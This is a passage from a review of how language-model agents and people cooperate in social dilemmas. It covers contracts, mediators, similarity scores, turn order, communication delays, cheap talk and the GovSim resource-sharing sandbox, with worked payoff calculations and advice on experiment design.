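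The quality of the proposals mattered too. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The share was about 22% lower in the other two games, mostly because the weaker models designed poor mediators. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made contributing each player's best choice, whatever the others did. Voting limited the damage from bad proposals because a group needed only one good proposal.

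The models differed in how well they used the winning proposal. GPT-4o was the most cooperative model in the original games but earned the least with a mediator, scoring 0.24 compared with at least 0.85 for Claude and both versions of Gemini. It sometimes concluded that delegating was best, then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". GPT-4o and Qwen failed to delegate consistently, which helps explain why mediation did so much worse than contracts in the three-player game.

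These individual scores measure earnings, so they are a poor guide to cooperation when contracts move points between agents. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because other agents transferred points to it. Claude scored only 0.56, and the researchers say the model could be too generous.

The proposal and voting stages also make it harder to say what caused the improvement. A model that has to design a contract must first think about which outcome would be good for everyone, and this alone might make it more cooperative. Researchers could measure this effect by letting agents propose and vote, then announcing that no contract will apply. They could also skip both stages and offer every group the same well-designed contract, which would show how well models respond to a contract they didn't have to invent.

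### Contracts in a marketplace

Contracts did much worse in a more complicated environment. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) ran a market with 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing in return. After 50 rounds, the researchers began adding scripted agents that always cheated.

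They tested one rule at a time and added up the average points earned by the original agents in each round.

| Added rule | First 50 rounds | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents can change trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | 318 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 852 |
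| Costly punishment | 189 | 685 |

Mediation raised earnings by 29%, while contracts and reputation lowered them. In CoopEval, agents dealt with one contract per game. Here they had to negotiate a new one for each deal, and they completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without an added rule. Agents also broke 21% of the contracts that came due, despite a 6-point fine. The fine was more than an agent could gain by holding back a single unit, so some agents may have lacked the goods they had promised.

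The number of trades can't fully explain earnings, although Ng and Shen argue that the two are linked. Agents with no added rule made about 50% more trades than those with a mediator but still earned less.

Unlike the agents in CoopEval, agents in this market were already trading profitably with no added rule. They could send messages, met the same neighbours repeatedly and saw each partner's record of past trades, so they had most of what repetition offers. Adding contracts therefore tests whether they improve on informal cooperation, whereas CoopEval tests whether contracts can get agents to cooperate when they would otherwise defect. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences in the table could be chance.

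### Contracts in code and in ordinary language

The form of a contract can matter. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents crossed a small board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the right colour for each step. Each agent started with mostly one colour, so on many boards it needed its partner to give up chips for some of its steps. Agents could promise to do this, but the promises weren't binding. The share of promised chips they failed to give up ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

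In some versions, agents could first negotiate a contract about who would pay for which squares. One type of contract became code that made the payments automatically, and an agent that couldn't pay lost all its points. Another type stayed in ordinary language, and a separate language model decided at each step whether the contract applied.

The coded contracts raised the pair's average earnings from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The ordinary-language contracts lowered the success rate on boards where each agent needed the other's help. With them, both agents reached the goal in 46% of games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a coded one.

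The two types of contract were about equally generous, each covering an average of about 1.3 squares per agent, while each agent on these boards needed help with two. Agents therefore still had to arrange more help, but those with ordinary-language contracts proposed less than half as many further deals as those with coded contracts. When they rejected a deal, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% for the other group. They seem to have relied too heavily on a contract that covered only part of the help they needed.

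This finding supports the wording view more than the rules view, although the two contracts also differed in who enforced them. Wyse and colleagues paired each model only with a copy of itself and ran most models once per board.

### Telling agents how similar they are

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up involving some of the CoopEval researchers. It tested nine models in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told agents how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%, without changing the payoffs or available moves. Without a similarity score, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, as in CoopEval.

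In the standard analysis, the score shouldn't matter, because defecting earns more whatever the partner does. But an agent might reason that a similar partner will probably make the same choice. Suppose it thinks its partner will match its choice with probability s and otherwise defect. With CoopEval's payoffs, it would then expect 2s points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperating is better if s is above one half.

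Six models behaved roughly this way, always defecting at a score of 0% and switching to full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, treating its partner's choice as independent of its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

Some models also cooperated when the score gave them no information. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 did so when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores based on random noise. For these models, at least part of the effect came from mentioning similarity, and a designer could easily mistake this for the effect of the score.

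Models can also fail to adjust their behaviour to information that should change it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game in which a group risks a collective loss if it contributes too little. When the behaviour of scripted partners made every contribution a waste of money, no model stopped contributing entirely, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled.

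## Whether agents move together, in turn or with a delay

When researchers told agents how similar they were to their partner, the agents still had to guess what the partner would do. A designer can remove this guess for one agent by letting it see the other's choice before it moves. The payoffs stay the same, but the two agents now face different decisions.

### What the second mover gains

If both agents move at once in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does. A selfish agent therefore has no reason to cooperate, even if it trusts the other to cooperate.

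If the agents move in turn, the second mover can cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, so the first mover can't exploit it by surprise. A selfish second mover still defects after either move, but the first mover may not know whether its partner is selfish. If it expects the second mover to return cooperation with probability q and to answer defection with defection, cooperating is worth 3q points on average and defecting is worth 1. Even a selfish first mover should therefore cooperate if q is above one third.

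Some second movers may also cooperate after a defection. If they do so with probability r, the first mover's expected payoff from defecting is 5r + (1 − r), or 1 + 4r, so it should cooperate only if 3q is greater than 1 + 4r. With r at 10%, q has to be above 47%. If the second mover is equally likely to cooperate after either move, defecting always gives the first mover a higher expected payoff, because its choice does not affect the second mover's.

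The threshold also depends on the payoffs. When r is zero, q has to be above one half with CoopEval's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but only above zero with the 10, 7, 0 and 0 that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used. With those payoffs, a first mover that defects expects to get nothing, so any chance of returned cooperation is enough.

Under the rules view, turn order should make no difference in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, but this assumes both players are selfish and know that about each other. Experiments with people have had mixed results. *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Ghidoni and Suetens, 2022) reports that the effect in single-round games seems to depend on the payoffs and on who takes part.

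### Repeated games played in turn

Repeating a game gives selfish players a reason to return cooperation. In theory, this requires the same minimum chance of another round whether players move at the same time or in turn. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that minimum is 50%. However, turn order does change the risk of trying to cooperate.

Suppose the chance of another round is 60%, so that an average of 1.5 rounds follow the first. A player can either defect in every round or cooperate until the other player defects. The table shows each strategy's payoff when the players move simultaneously.

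| | Partner cooperates until you defect | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate until partner defects** | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| **You always defect** | 6.5 | 2.5 |

Starting with cooperation gains one point against a cooperative partner and loses one point against an uncooperative one, so it makes sense only if at least half of the likely partners are cooperative. A second mover avoids this risk because it can see whether the first mover has cooperated, and if so, it does better by cooperating too. A first mover that expects the second to reason this way can also cooperate safely.

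Ghidoni and Suetens tested this with 540 people in Valencia. Each person played 50 repeated games, with a new partner for each game, and moved either simultaneously or in turn throughout. A lone defector earned 50 points, a lone cooperator 12, and each of two defectors 25. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48 points, and the chance of another round was 50% or 75%. The middle column below shows how confident a player in simultaneous play must be that the partner is cooperative to expect to earn more by cooperating than by defecting. The last column compares first-round cooperation in the last 20 games.

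| Reward and chance of another round | Confidence needed in simultaneous play | Effect of moving in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 32 points, 50% | Cooperation never pays | Little difference, both near 0% |
| 32 points, 75% | 81% | About 40 points higher |
| 40 points, 50% | 72% | About 40 points higher |
| 48 points, 50% | 38% | About 40 points higher |
| 40 points, 75% | 27% | Slightly higher, not significant |
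| 48 points, 75% | 16% | Little difference, both near 100% |

Turn order mattered most where cooperation was possible but risky. Seeing the first move hardly helped when agents couldn't gain from cooperating, and there was little left to improve when cooperation was already safe. A designer who compared simultaneous and sequential moves only in those two kinds of game would wrongly conclude that turn order has no effect.

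In the three settings where moving in turn had a large effect, first movers cooperated more often than people who moved simultaneously, and so did second movers who had just seen the first mover cooperate. Across all six settings, second movers returned cooperation between 44% and 95% of the time and rarely cooperated after a defection.

The results also suggest that people differ in more than how well they calculate. A few participants were responsible for most of the returned cooperation in the setting where it didn't pay, and a few were responsible for most of the defections in three of the settings where it paid well. In a 2021 experiment cited by Ghidoni and Suetens, Kartal and Müller found that moving in turn raised cooperation by about 20 points even when selfish players had no reason to cooperate, which would make sense if some second movers like to reciprocate.

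People needed practice before these differences appeared. Cooperation in the hopeless setting started well above zero and then collapsed, while in the other sequential settings it rose over the 50 games. A language model that plays one game from a fresh prompt has not had this practice, so testing it on a single game could understate or overstate the effect of turn order on agents that keep a record of past games.

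### How quickly players can respond

A player can also get some of the second mover's security by responding quickly, even if nobody formally moves first. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2009) had students in California play 60-second prisoner's dilemmas. Players could see their partner's current choice and switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. Their earnings depended on how long each combination of choices lasted.

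Two players who cooperated for the whole minute earned 10 points each, and a lone cooperator earned nothing. The researchers varied the payoff for a lone defector (14 or 18) and for mutual defection (4 or 8). In the second half of the sessions, the median rate of mutual cooperation was 93% with the easiest payoffs, 90% with the two intermediate sets and 81% with the hardest.

In other sessions, the program divided the minute into eight steps and hid the partner's choice until the end of each step. Average mutual cooperation was about 31%, compared with 71% in continuous time. When players made one hidden choice for the whole minute, the average was under 5%. Backward induction predicts defection in every version, since players always knew when the minute would end.

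Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of steps from 2 to 60, with payoffs of 18, 10, 4 and 0. Mutual cooperation rose almost linearly as the steps got shorter, from about 7% with 30-second steps to 56% with one-second steps on their fitted line.

Short steps reduce both what a player can gain by exploiting a partner and what it can lose by inviting cooperation. With these payoffs, defecting against a cooperator gains 8 points over a full minute, or 4 in a 30-second step but only 0.13 in a one-second step. A player who switches to cooperation while the partner defects loses 2 points in a 30-second step but 0.07 in a one-second step. In the continuous games, about 40% of such attempts succeeded because the partner followed, and most of the others lost almost nothing. Pairs typically reached a high level of cooperation within 10 to 20 seconds and kept it up until the last five seconds.

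Every version had the same length and the same money at stake, so neither can explain the result. But shorter steps let players choose more often as well as respond faster, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Fast responses may also help less in larger groups. Martínez-Martínez and Normann's players could switch at any moment too, but they cooperated far less in groups of nine than in pairs.

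Simulations of evolving strategies suggest the opposite. In these models, simple strategies become more common when they earn more, and no person or language model makes the choices. *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (2025) compares players who act at different times with players who act together, in games where their choices also change the environment. Some strategies can sustain full cooperation when players act at different times, but cooperation generally evolves less easily than when they act together. In 1993, Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance reported that cooperation in some spatial simulations disappeared once players no longer all moved at the same time.

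These findings are compatible with the human experiments. Ghidoni and Suetens's participants could work out that a second mover had good reason to return cooperation, whereas an evolving strategy spreads only if it does well against the others in its population. Which result applies better to a sandbox probably depends on whether its agents reason about each other or learn by trial and error.

### When moving first lowers contributions

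Moving in turn can also help a free rider. The economist Hal Varian showed in 1994 that it can reduce contributions to a public good if each extra contribution is worth less than the one before. The first player can then give nothing and leave the other to pay for the good.

Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, tested this with 192 students in Nottingham, who played 15 rounds with changing partners. Each of two players had 17 tokens, and every token they kept was worth 50 points to them. If the pot held G tokens, it paid each player

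t × (68G − G²) points,

with t at 1.32 for the high-return player and 0.89 for the low-return player.

One more token in a pot of G tokens therefore adds about t × (68 − 2G) points to a player's earnings. This gain stays above 50 points until the pot holds about 15 tokens for the high-return player, but only about 6 for the low-return player. If they move at the same time, the only equilibrium is for the high-return player to give 15 tokens and the low-return player to give none. The high-return player might threaten to give nothing, but the threat isn't credible because that player would still want to add tokens to a pot of 6.

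If the high-return player moves first, however, it can't add tokens later. It gives nothing, and a selfish low-return player then gives 6. The high-return player's earnings rise from 1,150 to 1,340 points, but the pair's total falls from 2,705 to 2,230.

| Who moved first | Predicted tokens in pot | Average tokens in pot |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15 | 14.3 |
| Low-return player | 15 | 13.3 |
| High-return player | 6 | 10.2 |

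Contributions fell when the high-return player moved first, but by less than half as much as Varian's theory predicts. Only 7% of these games ended with exactly the predicted contributions. When the low-return player moved first, almost half of the second movers gave less than would have maximised their own earnings. They mostly did this after the first mover had given two tokens or fewer, so Gächter and colleagues interpret it as punishment. First movers who tried to exploit their position therefore gained less than the theory suggests.

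In a second set of games, the researchers lowered the low-return player's t to 0.78. Theory then predicts 15 tokens whatever the order, and average contributions didn't differ significantly between the orders. Second movers were willing to punish a selfish first mover, but when the high-return player moved first and gave generously, they mostly left the contributing to that player instead of rewarding its generosity.

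Varian's argument doesn't apply to the five-agent public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, where each token returns 0.32 to its giver however much the others give. A selfish agent that moves later gives nothing regardless, so a first mover can't make it give more by giving less itself. The first mover can only hope that others follow its example. Giving all 20 tokens loses it 13.6, and it gets back 0.32 for each extra token the others give in response, so it gains only if the other four together give at least 43 more tokens than they otherwise would have.

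People don't reliably follow a first mover's example. In the earlier work that Ghidoni and Suetens review, results were mixed when everyone knew how valuable the public good was. In one experiment, having a player move first raised contributions when only that player knew the value, perhaps because the others could infer from a large contribution that giving was worthwhile.

### Delayed moves between language models

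The clearest experiment on timing with language models varied how long each move took to arrive. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) adapted Friedman and Oprea's game for pairs of agents running on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4. The payoffs included the usual 5, 3 and 1. Each game lasted 60 simulated seconds, and both agents made a choice every second.

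An agent's choice took effect after a delay of between 0 and 20 seconds, and its partner learned of the choice only when it took effect. The prompt described the delay and instructed agents to maximise their own reward, but didn't suggest using the delay to exploit anyone. Agents chose once a second in every version, so the experiment, unlike Friedman and Oprea's, separates the speed of responses from the number of choices.

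Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, dropped at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20. Mutual defection hardly changed, but the share of time in which one agent defected while the other cooperated rose and then fell.

The drop occurs because a delay gives defectors more time to profit before retaliation takes effect. If both agents have a five-second delay, a partner learns of a defection only when it takes effect, and even an immediate response takes another five seconds. The defector collects 5 points instead of 3 throughout those five seconds. Some agents also seem to have misread the delay as tolerance. One wrote of its partner, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and then chose to defect.

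Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to fewer retaliations. Their agents mostly copied their partner's last move and often returned to cooperation soon after defecting. At moderate delays, one defection could set off a chain in which each agent exploited the other in turn. At long delays, more time passed between one exploitation and the next, so fewer occurred. The researchers reproduced this pattern with simple simulated players that usually copied their partner and otherwise defected more often as the delay grew. This shows that the explanation could work, but not that it is why the language models behaved this way.

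The length of the game may have produced much of the recovery. With a 20-second delay, a defection chosen at the start takes effect at second 20, and an immediate retaliation takes effect at second 40. A reply to that retaliation would arrive at second 60, when the game is over. Nishimoto and colleagues scored only the last 20 seconds, so at the longest delay they measured choices that agents had made between seconds 20 and 40, before a chain of retaliation could develop. At a five-second delay, agents had time for several rounds of retaliation before the scoring began.

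The agents' short memory is another possible cause, because each prompt listed only the changes from the past 15 seconds. At a 20-second delay, an agent's own defection would have dropped off the list before its partner's retaliation arrived, so the agent may not have connected the two. Longer games with a longer memory would show whether cooperation really recovers.

Each condition had only ten trials, and all agents were assigned the same personality, which was highly agreeable, highly neurotic and not very conscientious. The agreeableness probably made them quicker to return to cooperation, and the explanation for the recovery depends on that habit. An agent without an assigned personality might respond to the same delay by defecting permanently. The initial drop is more convincing than the recovery because it appeared in both models and fits what Friedman and Oprea found with people.

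Drew Fudenberg, Yuhta Ishii and Scott Kominers proved in 2014 that players can sustain cooperation even when information arrives late, if they wait long enough before responding to it. Designers could test whether models can follow this strategy when a prompt explains it.

### Keeping simultaneous moves simultaneous

The program that runs a sandbox can accidentally make a game sequential when the experimenter meant it to be simultaneous. It usually queries agents one after another. If it adds each reply to a shared history straight away, the next agent's prompt will contain a move that the agent shouldn't have seen, and the first agent won't know that the others can see its choice.

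In a five-agent public goods game where agents move in turn, the last agent would know the other four contributions before making its own. A conditional cooperator would give different amounts depending on its place in the order, and the experimenter might mistake this for a difference between models.

To prevent this, the program has to buffer the replies. It builds every agent's prompt from the same copy of the history and collects all the choices before working out the payoffs and updating the history. Experimenters can check for leaks by looking at the first round across many games, when agents have no shared past. If one agent's choice helps to predict another's in games with identical prompts, the program may be revealing moves too early.

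Even with buffering, a model might behave differently depending on whether the prompt calls it "Agent 1" or "Agent 2", or on where it appears in a list of players. Swapping the names and positions between games would stop any such effect from biasing the averages.

The wording of the prompt can also suggest an order. Capra, Holt and Lin (2025), in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, tested people who knew who moved first but couldn't see the earlier move, which in theory is the same as moving together. But in a traveller's dilemma with claims from 4 to 8, 37% of first movers made the lowest claim, the equilibrium choice, compared with 15% of second movers. The order made no significant difference in a trust game.

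This partly supports the wording view's prediction that mentioning an earlier move can matter even when the move itself is not revealed, at least for people. Capra and colleagues had considered that first movers might act as if the other player could see their choice, but that should have led first movers to name the highest number. Telling an agent that its partner "has already chosen" may therefore change its behaviour in a way that is hard to predict. Pal and colleagues avoid this by telling the agents that neither will know the other's choice when deciding.

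Cooperation also depends on what the program reveals after agents move. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), payoffs depended on a price determined only by the sum of all agents' actions. Groups learned to cooperate when they could see each agent's action, but behaved erratically when they could see only the sum, even though that was all they needed to calculate their payoffs. One possible reason is that an agent can't reciprocate if it doesn't know who did what.

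Some sandboxes have no fixed turns. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, built an agent that plays the party game Mafia with people in a group chat. The program repeatedly prompts a language model to choose between speaking and waiting. If the model chooses to speak, the program makes a second call to write the message. Messages that arrive during this process don't affect what the agent writes. The program waits one second per word to imitate typing, so an average message of about 11 words appears at least 11 seconds after the agent last read the chat. In a social dilemma, an agent like this could respond to a move its partner had already reversed.

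### What is known about turn order in language models

Researchers have rarely tested the same language models on the same social dilemma with both simultaneous and sequential moves. Most of the evidence comes from games that use only one of these formats, or from tasks where speaking order matters for other reasons.

In *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?* (Bauer, Liebich and Kosfeld, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo played a sequential prisoner's dilemma. It cooperated more than people did and expected people to cooperate more than they do. Its choices were still consistent with a standard model of preferences for fairness and efficiency. A first mover that overestimates the chance of returned cooperation will cooperate even when this loses it points. But the study compares GPT-4 Turbo with people, so it doesn't show how much of the cooperation came from moving in turn.

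In *Everyone Contributes!*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025) used a sequential public goods game to train teams of language models to solve problems together. Each agent sees either the previous agent's work or everything written so far, then adds its own. The researchers prove that every agent contributes in the game's only equilibrium. The trained teams outperformed single models on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

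Liang and colleagues also changed the rewards, adding a bonus for good individual work and a penalty for everyone if the team fails, so their result isn't evidence that turn order by itself produces cooperation. Their proof assumes that every agent produces at least something useful, which rules out complete free riding. They left out the version in which agents can't see each other's work, and instead compared their teams with a system that uses a central coordinator and differs in more than turn order.

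Studies of conversation show that speaking order can affect language models, though not necessarily their willingness to cooperate. *CalBench* (2026) has agents schedule meetings while protecting private information. Agents that spoke first had an average excess privacy loss of 4.71, compared with 3.78 for those that spoke later, but order had little effect on the quality of the schedules. *When Order Matters* (2026) notes that changing the speaking order in a debate changes both what later agents write and where each argument appears, and that earlier studies had not systematically isolated this effect.

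A direct test in the prisoner's dilemma would need three versions of the same prompt. In the first, the agents choose simultaneously. In the second, one agent sees the other's move before choosing. In the third, that agent is told only that the other has moved. A difference between the first and third versions would come from the wording, and a further difference in the second would come from seeing the move.

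The researchers could also replace the first mover with a script, to measure how often each model cooperates after cooperation and after defection. These rates are the q and r that determine whether cooperating first is worthwhile. Affonso's repeated games give a rough idea of how much they might vary between models. If Claude Opus 4.6 answered a first move as it answered its partner's previous move in those games, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a first mover would earn about 2.8 points by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting. Against GPT-5 Nano, it would earn less than 0.1 by cooperating and about 1 by defecting. A selfish first mover should therefore cooperate with Claude Opus 4.6 and defect against GPT-5 Nano, if it knows which model it is facing.

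## Whether a chance to talk raises cooperation

If the designer lets agents send messages, an agent can ask its partner how it will behave. The partner can lie, though, and in most sandboxes lying loses it no points. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" and have worked out when they should change what self-interested players do.

### What a free message can change

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that messages that are free to send can carry information between two parties with similar interests, but carry less as those interests diverge. The players' interests are closer in the stag hunt, where each does best when both cooperate, than in the prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does.

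Suppose two players get 5 points each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. A player who thinks its partner will hunt stag with probability p expects 5p points from hunting stag and 1 + 2p from hunting hare, so stag is better when p is above one third. Swapping the 5 and the 3 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, where the player expects 3p points from cooperating and 1 + 4p from defecting.

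| Chance that partner cooperates | Stag hunt: stag | Stag hunt: hare | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | Prisoner's dilemma: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 4.6 |

If a message convinces a player that its partner is 50% likely to cooperate, up from 20%, the player's best choice in the stag hunt changes to cooperating. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best choice however likely the partner is to cooperate, and its advantage grows as the player becomes more confident that the partner will.

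Even in the stag hunt, a player has some reason to doubt its partner's messages. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player who plans to hunt hare may still want its partner to hunt stag, because it then gets 3 points instead of 1. It would therefore promise to hunt stag whatever it planned to do. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin discussed this objection in a 1996 review of cheap talk, but noted that a player whose promise is believed will want to keep it, because hunting stag is then its own best choice. The objection doesn't apply if a hare is worth the same whatever the partner does, because a hare hunter then gains nothing by misleading its partner.

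### Talk between people

People cooperate more when they can talk, even in games where a selfish player should ignore what others say. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 effect sizes and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average with communication is higher than about 84% of the results without it. Face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by 1.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.46 for written messages. The figure for written messages is the better benchmark for language models, which usually exchange only text.

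Balliet also found that talk helped more in larger groups. In repeated games, it made no significant difference whether people talked before they started or while they were playing.

A much larger meta-analysis, *Institutions and Cooperation* (2025) by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, compared nine features of prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. It drew on six decades of research with nearly 230,000 participants. Communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments) raised cooperation the most. Group size and the way experimenters matched players had less consistent effects.

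One explanation is that people dislike breaking their word. Earlier work that Anwar and Georgalos (2026) review in *Playing Against the Machine* suggests that discussion leads people to commit to cooperating, and that they mostly follow through. A player who loses something by breaking a promise, even if only a clear conscience, has different payoffs from those in the table above.

Talk doesn't always help, however. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2013 experiment by Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and Maria Bigoni in which strangers could make promises in a fixed format but could monitor behaviour only at the level of the group, and cooperation did not rise. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* presents a mathematical model in which non-binding messages alone can't sustain cooperation in a large population where anonymous agents meet at random. Messages can sustain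 it in a structured population, where agents that respond to them help to protect those that always cooperate.

Talking also helps people cooperate in the stag hunt. In *Communication increases cooperation among students* (2025), pairs reached the better outcome more often as the trials went on, but only if they could communicate.

### One word in a stag hunt

One of the largest effects of talk on language models also comes from a stag hunt. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Hachem Madmoun and Salem Lahlou had groups of four different models (Mixtral, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3) play for three rounds. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. If anyone hunted hare, the hare hunters got 3 and the stag hunters got nothing.

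Without messages, the cooperation rate was 0%. When each agent had to broadcast a single word before choosing, it was 96.7%.

A hare is always worth 3 points in this game, so a selfish agent should hunt stag if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will too. If the others choose independently and are equally likely to hunt stag, each must be at least 67% likely to do so, because 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 is about 0.3. With only one partner, 30% would be enough. Agents in larger groups therefore need more confidence in each of the others, which may be one reason why talk helps larger groups more in Balliet's data.

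Agents also had little reason to lie, because a hare hunter gained nothing from misleading the others, so a short, clear signal could be enough. "Stag" made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Some agents tried "together" or "cooperate", which worked less well, perhaps because neither word names one of the two moves.

How often groups failed to cooperate without messages depended partly on which models were in them. Madmoun and Lahlou also formed groups from two pairs of models, with both models in each pair from the same family. These groups cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% with them.

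Some of the rise in cooperation may have come from the instructions that accompanied the chance to send a word. Before agents chose their word, the prompt gave them the goal of sending a message that would help them coordinate with the others. It also included a suggestion to consider which word would convince the others to coordinate. Agents in the silent version received neither instruction. A designer could test for this effect by keeping the instructions and replacing the words that agents receive with random ones.

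Madmoun and Lahlou also tested the effect of talking in a ten-round public goods game with punishment. With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, agents had an incentive to free ride. Contributions rose from 48% to 71% of tokens when agents could talk, a much smaller change than in the stag hunt, as the theory would suggest. Still, a selfish agent should have ignored the messages unless they changed its expectations about later rounds or punishment.

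With a multiplier of 4, contributions rose from 55% to 100% when agents could talk, and those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-preview rose from 0% to 100%. But with four players, this multiplier returns each token in full to the agent that gave it, so agents lose nothing by giving. This version therefore isn't a social dilemma and offers little evidence about whether talk can overcome selfish incentives.

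The paper also reports that letting agents talk lowered their earnings when the multiplier was 1.6, supposedly because cooperative agents became targets for exploitation and punishment. The reported earnings are hard to trust, though, because ten rounds of full giving with a multiplier of 4 should earn each agent 800 tokens, but the paper gives 480.

### A monthly meeting about a shared resource

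In the stag hunt, an agent needs to know only whether the others will join in, but agents that share a lake must also work out how much they can safely take. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in a sandbox called GovSim, using models that are now old. Five copies of one model manage a lake, a pasture or a river for up to 12 months.

The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, and each month goes through the same steps:

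1. The agents review what they remember and plan ahead.
2. Each agent privately decides how much to catch, and the program carries out all the decisions at once. If the agents ask for more fish than there are, it distributes the available fish at random.
3. A mayor, played by the program, announces what each agent caught.
4. The agents hold a group discussion. A model writes each remark, chooses who speaks next and can end the conversation.
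5. The remaining fish double in number, up to 100 tons.

If fewer than five tons remain, the lake has collapsed and fishing ends.

If five agents catch 10 tons of fish each, 50 tons remain in the lake and double to 100, so the agents can repeat this every month and catch 600 tons in a year. If they catch 12 tons each, 40 tons remain and double to 80 for the second month. The same catch then leaves 20 tons, which double to 40. In the third month the agents catch all 40 and empty the lake, for a total of 160 tons.

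Discussion can have only a limited effect because it starts after the first catch. Many of the models emptied the lake, pasture or river in the first month, before they could agree on anything. Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of discussion only on the four models that lasted the full year in more than 10% of their runs. They removed the discussion and measured how often an agent took more than the sustainable amount.

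Averaged over all four models and three settings, agents took too much in about 24% of decisions with discussion and 45% without it, so talk cut overuse almost in half. The paper describes this as a 21% reduction in one place and 22% in another, but its detailed results show that these are percentage points.

| Model | Overuse with talk | Overuse without talk | Months survived with talk | Months survived without talk |
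|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.8% | 47.8% | 9.3 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15.7% | 41.0% | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 21.0% | 56.4% | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 47.0% | 34.9% | 4.5 | 5.9 |

Talking had a much weaker effect on survival. It added about one month on average, and neither this difference nor the difference in total catch was statistically significant. On the lake, GPT-4o agents lasted all 12 months with or without discussion, although overuse rose from 0.4% to 31.7% when they couldn't talk. Some agents must have taken more than their share while others took less. Talking seems to have helped agents follow a common limit more than it helped them save the resource.

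Qwen-110B did worse with discussion on both measures. This fits the model view, since the same meeting had opposite effects on different models. The difference may come partly from what the agents said. About 80% of GPT-4o's remarks were negotiation, meaning attempts to persuade others, reach agreement or object to something. Qwen's agents negotiated in only 20% of their remarks about the pasture and 30% about the river, and mostly shared information or proposed solutions. But on the lake they negotiated in two thirds of their remarks and still gained nothing from talking, so a lack of negotiation can't be the whole explanation.

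Talk may also have helped by spreading a correct calculation rather than by building trust. In most conversations, agents settled on a limit at or below the sustainable amount, so an agent that had calculated the limit correctly could pass it on to agents that had not. In a separate test, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the resource began to shrink. Groups survived four months longer on average, although this test covered more models, including many weak ones. A designer could test whether discussion does more than spread this number by stating the limit in the prompt and comparing runs with and without discussion.

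### People playing a language model

Repetition gives players a reason to care about messages even in the prisoner's dilemma. Anwar and Georgalos tested this between March and June 2026 by having 234 people play seven repeated games each. If one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 37 points and the cooperator got none. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. Games had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, so they lasted five rounds on average.

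Suppose each player either always defects or cooperates until its partner defects. If both start by cooperating, they get 150 points each on average. If only one does, it gets 68 points and the defector gets 105. If both always defect, they get 85 each. Compared with always defecting, starting with cooperation gains 45 points against a cooperative partner and loses 17 against an uncooperative one, so it is the better choice if the chance of a cooperative partner is above 17/62, or about 27%. Over the whole game, the players face something like a stag hunt, and a believable message can change the best choice.

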